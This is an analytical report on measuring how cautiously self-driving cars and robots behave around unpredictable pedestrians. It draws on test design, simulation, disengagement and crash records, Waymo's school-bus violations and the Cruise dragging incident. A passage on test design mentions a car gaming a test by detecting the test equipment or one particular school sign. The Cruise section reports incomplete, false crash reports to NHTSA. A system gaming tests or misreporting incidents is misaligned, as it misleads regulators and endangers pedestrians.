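A car with a 0.2-second delay can just stop within 7 m from 19 mph by braking at 7 m/s². From 16 mph, it can stop in that distance without exceeding 0.5 g, which is not a conflict under the threshold Waymo's researchers used. Car A might do very well in Euro NCAP's test, but here it would hit the child at about 17 mph. Car B protects the child but also crawls past a trailer with nobody behind it, and only Car C adjusts its speed to the danger.

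A car should pass only if it also avoids hitting the dummy and, before the dummy appears, drives at the same speed as in the empty runs. The speed requirement prevents a car from passing by detecting the equipment. The tester should change the cues between tests, or developers could train a car to slow for one particular school sign.

The pass marks in this test are based on stopping distances. A regulator could instead set them by measuring how fast careful people drive on the same track, which would put a number on the "careful and competent driver" standard in British law. The test could be adapted for a warehouse by replacing the van with a stack of pallets and the school with a busy aisle behind the stack.

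### From simulated people to real ones

A test track can't provide millions of runs, so most testing takes place in simulation. A simulated collision rate applies to real streets only if the simulated people misbehave in the same ways as real people, and as often.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* scripts five kinds of pedestrian: those who hesitate, suddenly speed up, turn back, stop in the road or rush out from hiding. These cover something like the toddler who fell in the crosswalk, but not her father, who ran towards the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) instead trains a simulated pedestrian and checks it for ten behaviours that earlier studies observed in people, from deciding when to step out to crossing in stages. This check can show that a behaviour occurs in the simulation, but a developer also needs to know how often it occurs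 on a particular street.

The surrounding traffic has to be realistic too. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, recorded vehicles couldn't yield to the inserted person, and in 124 of 644 tests a recorded vehicle and the person overlapped. Leaving those tests out didn't change the collision trends for pedestrians and cyclists.

It is harder to get the rate of unexpected behavior right. In the busiest test in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, 30% of pedestrians cross unexpectedly, which the researchers meant as a stress test. The test can help engineers compare planners, but it can't be used to predict how many people a car would hit per million miles.

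Liu and colleagues make dangerous actions more common in their simulated traffic, then weight each run to correct for it. Developers can do the same with training drives. Suppose a child runs out once in 100,000 real passes but once in ten simulated ones. Each simulated collision then counts as 1/10,000 of a collision, so if the car hits 50 children in 10,000 simulated passes, the estimate is one collision in two million real passes.

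The estimate depends on how often children are assumed to run out in reality. Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers briefly overlook nearby vehicles, and adjust the frequency of these errors until the crashes match real crash statistics. That is a sensible check, but for children running out it would leave a large uncertainty. Suppose human drivers hit a child once in a million passes. This would be the case if a child runs out once in 100,000 passes and drivers hit one in ten of them, but also if a child runs out once in 10,000 passes and drivers hit one in a hundred. The simulated car hit 50 of the 1,000 children who ran out, or one in 20, so it would have half as many collisions as human drivers in the first case and five times as many in the second.

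To tell these apart, a company has to count the children who run out and are not hit. Its cars can do this while a safety driver is still on board. If the simulator predicts that people will step out in front of the cars 12 times in 10,000 miles and the cars record 40 cases, the simulated streets are too safe, and the company should correct them before relying on the estimated collision rate.

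## What disengagement and incident reports show

Regulators have collected public records of automated driving for about a decade. The oldest records count how often test cars stopped driving themselves, and later ones count crashes, but neither kind was designed to measure precautions against what bystanders might do.

### California's disengagement reports

A disengagement happens when the automated system or the safety driver takes a test vehicle out of automated mode. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test on public roads to report disengagements every year if the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. For each disengagement, the company gives the date, the type of road, who ended automated mode and a short description of the cause. It also reports how many miles its cars drove in automated mode.

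Between September 2014 and November 2015, cars from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove 424,331 miles in automated mode and disengaged 341 times. The project sorted the causes of these disengagements into categories in its first report to the DMV.

| Cause given by Google | Disengagements |
|---|---|
| Perception discrepancy | 119 |
| Software discrepancy | 80 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 55 |
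| Hardware discrepancy | 39 |
| Recklessly behaving road user | 23 |
| Weather | 13 |
| Incorrect prediction of other road users | 8 |
| Construction zone or emergency vehicle | 4 |

Incorrect predictions account for 8 of the 341 disengagements, or one every 53,000 miles. That count probably understates the problem. If a child ran out from behind a van and the safety driver braked, an engineer could blame the child's recklessness, the sensors or the prediction software. Choosing the category "recklessly behaving road user" attributes the event to the child, even if a more cautious car would have slowed beforehand.

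Google also used simulation to replay the 69 cases in which the driver had taken over for safety, and concluded that the car would have touched something in 13 of them. That count is more informative than the total because it separates the takeovers that prevented a collision from those that probably didn't. But a car that passes a school too fast causes no disengagement if no child appears and the safety driver doesn't object.

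Readers can't use the counts to rank companies either. Suppose one company tests for 10,000 miles in a crowded city centre and another for 100,000 miles on motorways, and each reports ten disengagements. The second company's cars drove ten times as far per disengagement, but they may never have encountered a pedestrian. Companies also train their safety drivers differently, and one that tells them to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements, and so rank lower, than one that tells them to wait.

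In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with more frequent reports on system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles driven. Hard braking would be the most useful addition for judging how well cars take precautions, since a car that slows down early seldom needs to brake hard. Interpreting the figures would still require a count of the pedestrians each fleet encountered, because a fleet could brake hard less often by driving where few people walk.

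### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

NHTSA has compiled the main national crash record in the United States since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order applies to companies whose vehicles have automation above Level 1, so it covers advanced driver assistance as well as driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues explain that a company must report a driverless car's crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This prevents a company from leaving out a crash because its software handed over control just before impact.

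At first, companies had to report any physical contact, so the records include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park and others hit by parking-gate arms. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold for property damage to roughly the level at which drivers have to report a crash to the police. Crash counts from before and after that date therefore aren't directly comparable.

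Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered only 977 separate incidents. Companies had filed updates as new records, and two companies had often reported the same crash. General Motors duplicated Cruise's reports, for example, because the reporting order names both companies. The researchers removed incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving, along with two whose narratives were too incomplete to classify, which left 736 crashes.

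They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police, and only 15% of the 39 crashes with pedestrians. Comparing a company's raw total with police figures for human drivers therefore makes the company look much worse than it is.

The narratives are short accounts written by the companies. Companies had redacted parts of nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read, and in some cases the whole text. Phrases such as "sustained minor damage" can describe anything from a scratch to a dented door. The researchers want NHTSA to forbid complete redactions and use standard codes for damage and injuries.

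Reports under the order include the car's speed before the crash, but a single speed is little evidence of how cautiously the car was driving. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision to NHTSA under the order five days afterwards. Like Waymo's public account, an entry of 17 mph would leave the car's approach unclear. An investigator would also need the car's speed over the previous ten seconds or so and when the software first detected the child.

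### How often Waymo's cars hit pedestrians and cyclists

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. They excluded motorways and counted only police-reportable crashes. Waymo's own comparison, which covered 170.7 million miles by December 2025, counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury.

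The table gives the number of crashes in each comparison and the number to expect if human drivers had covered the same distance.

| Comparison | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 76% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |
| Teoh and colleagues, cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 19% more | 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many |
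| Waymo, pedestrians | 5 | 66 | 92% fewer | 82% to 98% fewer |
| Waymo, cyclists | 7 | 46 | 85% fewer | 69% to 94% fewer |

The ranges for Waymo's figures come from a simple calculation that treats the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The two comparisons disagree most about cyclists, partly because of chance, since three crashes are too few to show much. But the human drivers in Waymo's comparison also have much higher crash rates than those in Teoh and colleagues' comparison. Per million miles, Waymo's human drivers have 0.39 crashes that injure pedestrians and 0.27 that injure cyclists. Teoh and colleagues' drivers have 0.08 police-reported crashes with pedestrians and 0.05 with cyclists over the same distance.

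Waymo makes two adjustments that raise the human rate. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so it multiplies the recorded number by almost 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Those tend to be dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues' urban areas include quiet suburbs. Human crash rates vary widely by location. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

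Both adjustments are reasonable in principle. A car driving in central San Francisco meets many more cyclists than one in a suburb, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. The size of the location adjustment is harder to check than that of the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without the latter, Waymo's cars would still have 89% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 78% fewer with cyclists.

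A harsher test is to apply Teoh and colleagues' human crash rates to Waymo's 170.7 million miles. At those rates, human drivers would have about 14 crashes with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists, compared with Waymo's 5 and 7. This is only a rough check because the definitions don't match exactly. Waymo still has about 65% fewer crashes with pedestrians, but its advantage with cyclists shrinks to a difference that could easily be chance. There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than average drivers do, but the evidence for cyclists depends much more on the choice of comparison.

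The average driver is also a more lenient standard than a careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate doesn't by itself make a vehicle "safe".

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. If a robotaxi pulls out too sharply and a cyclist falls while swerving to avoid it, the injury doesn't count against Waymo in these figures. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes some of the harm a car would cause by driving carelessly.

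### Low injury rates from caution or from braking

Two fleets can have the same injury rate for different reasons. Suppose cars in one fleet pass parked vehicles at 20 mph, respond in 0.2 seconds and brake at 7 m/s². Cars in the other pass at 25 mph, respond in 0.1 seconds and brake at 9 m/s². If a child runs out 10 m ahead of a car from each fleet, the slower car stops in 7.5 m and the faster one in 8.1 m. Neither hits the child, so both companies report no injuries.

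On a wet road, both cars might brake at only 5 m/s². The slower car needs 9.8 m to stop and still avoids her. The faster one needs 13.6 m and hits her at about 13 mph. A crash record from a dry summer would not have shown this difference, because the faster fleet had been able to rely on its brakes every time.

Counting which party ran into the other does not help either, because a car that had been standing still for ten seconds and one that had just cut across a cycle lane could both be recorded as struck. Across all the companies in their study, Teoh and colleagues found 20 police-reportable collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or people on scooters and similar devices. The automated vehicle struck the other party in only three. In the others, the person ran into the car or several vehicles were involved.

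Regulators could learn more from how often a car braked for a pedestrian or cyclist at more than 0.5 g, the threshold that Scanlon and colleagues used for an urgent manoeuvre. If a child ran out 12 m ahead on a dry road, the slower car could stop by braking at about 0.4 g, but the faster one would need almost 0.6 g. With enough encounters, the fleet that slowed down earlier would have fewer urgent stops, if both fleets drove on similar streets.

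### Passing stopped school buses

Deciding how cautious to be is unusually simple near a stopped school bus with flashing red lights. Children may be walking around the bus, some of them hidden behind it. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped, so a car doesn't have to estimate the probability that a child is there.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses and then drove on. A case in Georgia prompted the first federal investigation. According to NHTSA, a car with no safety operator stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the front crossing arm near children who were getting off, and then the extended stop arm.

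Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Its software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had caused no trouble with stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

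The car was predicting what the bus driver intended to do, when it should have been waiting because children might walk out from behind the bus. The software then prioritized making way for the bus over staying stopped. Waymo corrected this, so the car no longer moves out of the way of another vehicle when it should be stationary for a school bus.

According to Waymo, the first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus's stop arm. Its engineers found the fault in October, and the company sent the correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million a week that October, so 12 citations in seven weeks is less than one per million miles. That rate means little because most of those miles involved no stopped school bus.

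The recall report also notes that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". This describes collision avoidance, but the law requires conflict avoidance, which means the car has to wait. Quick braking would help a child who stepped out in front of a car, but waiting would be safer. A letter from the Austin school district, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), describes a car that passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road".

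The November update didn't stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but that the district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after the company said it had updated its software. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so and cited 19 documented cases in the city. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

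### A wrong answer from remote assistance

One of the January cases had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, towards a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what followed, partly from video:

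1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three human-driven vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human-driven vehicle passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo car.
5. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

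Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not said why the assistant gave the wrong answer or determined a probable cause.

The car had taken the right precaution and abandoned it because of one word from a person more than a thousand miles away. A better rule would treat the answer as evidence that could be wrong. Suppose the car's software is 90% sure that the signals are active, and assistants answer this question wrongly 5% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

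0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

At 32%, the car should send its question again or wait for the bus to move. Waiting would have delayed an empty car by perhaps half a minute. The figures are invented, but the car can only have sent the question because its own assessment was uncertain, and a mistaken "No" could put a child at risk, rather than cause the short delay that would follow a mistaken "Yes".

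Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, which supports Waymo's claim that people often break this law. It also shows why average behaviour is a poor standard here, since a careful and competent driver would have stayed where she was, whatever the others did. Four of the five passed before the Waymo car moved, so using other drivers as a clue to hidden people can mislead.

The NTSB's account omits the car's approach speed, how hard it braked, and how far from the bus it stopped, all of which an investigator would need to judge how cautiously the car was driven before it stopped. It also omits how fast the car then passed the bus. At 5 mph, a car with a 0.2-second delay before braking could stop within a metre if a child appeared, but at the street's 35 mph limit it would need more than 20 m.

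### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 correction was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the correction. Claims Journal reports totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure matches the one in NHTSA's email a year earlier, so it probably leaves out the later cases.

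That finding proves that the correction didn't stop the violations, but not that it had no effect. Suppose the faulty software caused ten incidents a month for two months, and the corrected software caused a quarter as many each month over the next nine months of school. There would be 20 incidents before the correction and about 22 after it, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 75%. The growth of Waymo's fleet would also increase the later number.

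Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total counts as confidential. The calculation also requires the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met in each period. Waymo could probably produce that number, since its cars record their surroundings.

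Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket. The first known incident, in September 2025, produced no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company could strengthen its claim by publishing how many times its cars have passed a stopped bus since March, with or without a ticket.

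### Why the Cruise robotaxi moved again

Crash records can also omit the most important part of an incident. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel published its report and Exponent's analysis in January 2024.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when the robotaxi and a human-driven car set off on a green light. The human-driven car hit her first. According to Exponent, the robotaxi had slowed only from 19.1 mph to 18.6 mph when it struck her. A car braking at 7 m/s² loses that 0.5 mph in about 0.03 seconds, so the robotaxi had barely begun to brake.

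An earlier precaution might have helped. While the pedestrian was still in the next lane, the car was accelerating towards the crossing because nothing in its own lane required it to stop. A careful driver might have waited until she reached the kerb, as they would for a child who had stopped halfway. Waiting would also have left more room if the other car hit her.

The car moved a second time because its software detected a collision but classified it as a hit on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision. Having lost track of the woman, the car dragged her as it drove on, reaching 7.7 mph, until it detected a fault at its wheels and stopped. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

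Pulling over after a minor collision is a precaution because it clears the traffic lane. It was the wrong one here because the car hadn't located the person. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known something had been hit and would have investigated before driving on. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the car would remain stopped after a collision like this one.

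Cruise's first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order left out that its robotaxi had dragged a woman after hitting her. Anyone relying on those reports would have concluded that the robotaxi hit her after another driver's car had thrown her into its path, and then stopped. Engineers would have had reason to work on faster braking rather than on the check that was missing before the car moved off. Cruise later agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000.

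### Delivery, security and household robots

No public record of comparable detail covers robots that travel on pavements or indoors. The Standing General Order concerns vehicles on public roads. US employers must report severe workplace injuries, such as those that put a worker in hospital, but the short descriptions they submit rarely include a robot's speed or what its sensors detected. Hospital records can show that a household product injured a toddler, but not whether the machine had checked the space behind it.

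Press reports fill some of the gap, but they often depend on two irreconcilable accounts. In July 2016, a Knightscope security robot patrolling a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. The company said the robot steered away to avoid him, and he ran backwards into it and fell. Both accounts describe a small child moving unpredictably near a heavy machine, which is reason enough to slow down, but neither gives the robot's speed when he first came near.

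A handful of such stories isn't enough to establish how often these robots hurt people without a count of the hours or miles they operate around people. A city that licenses delivery robots could require that count, along with a report of every contact with a person that includes speed and sensor data from the preceding ten seconds.
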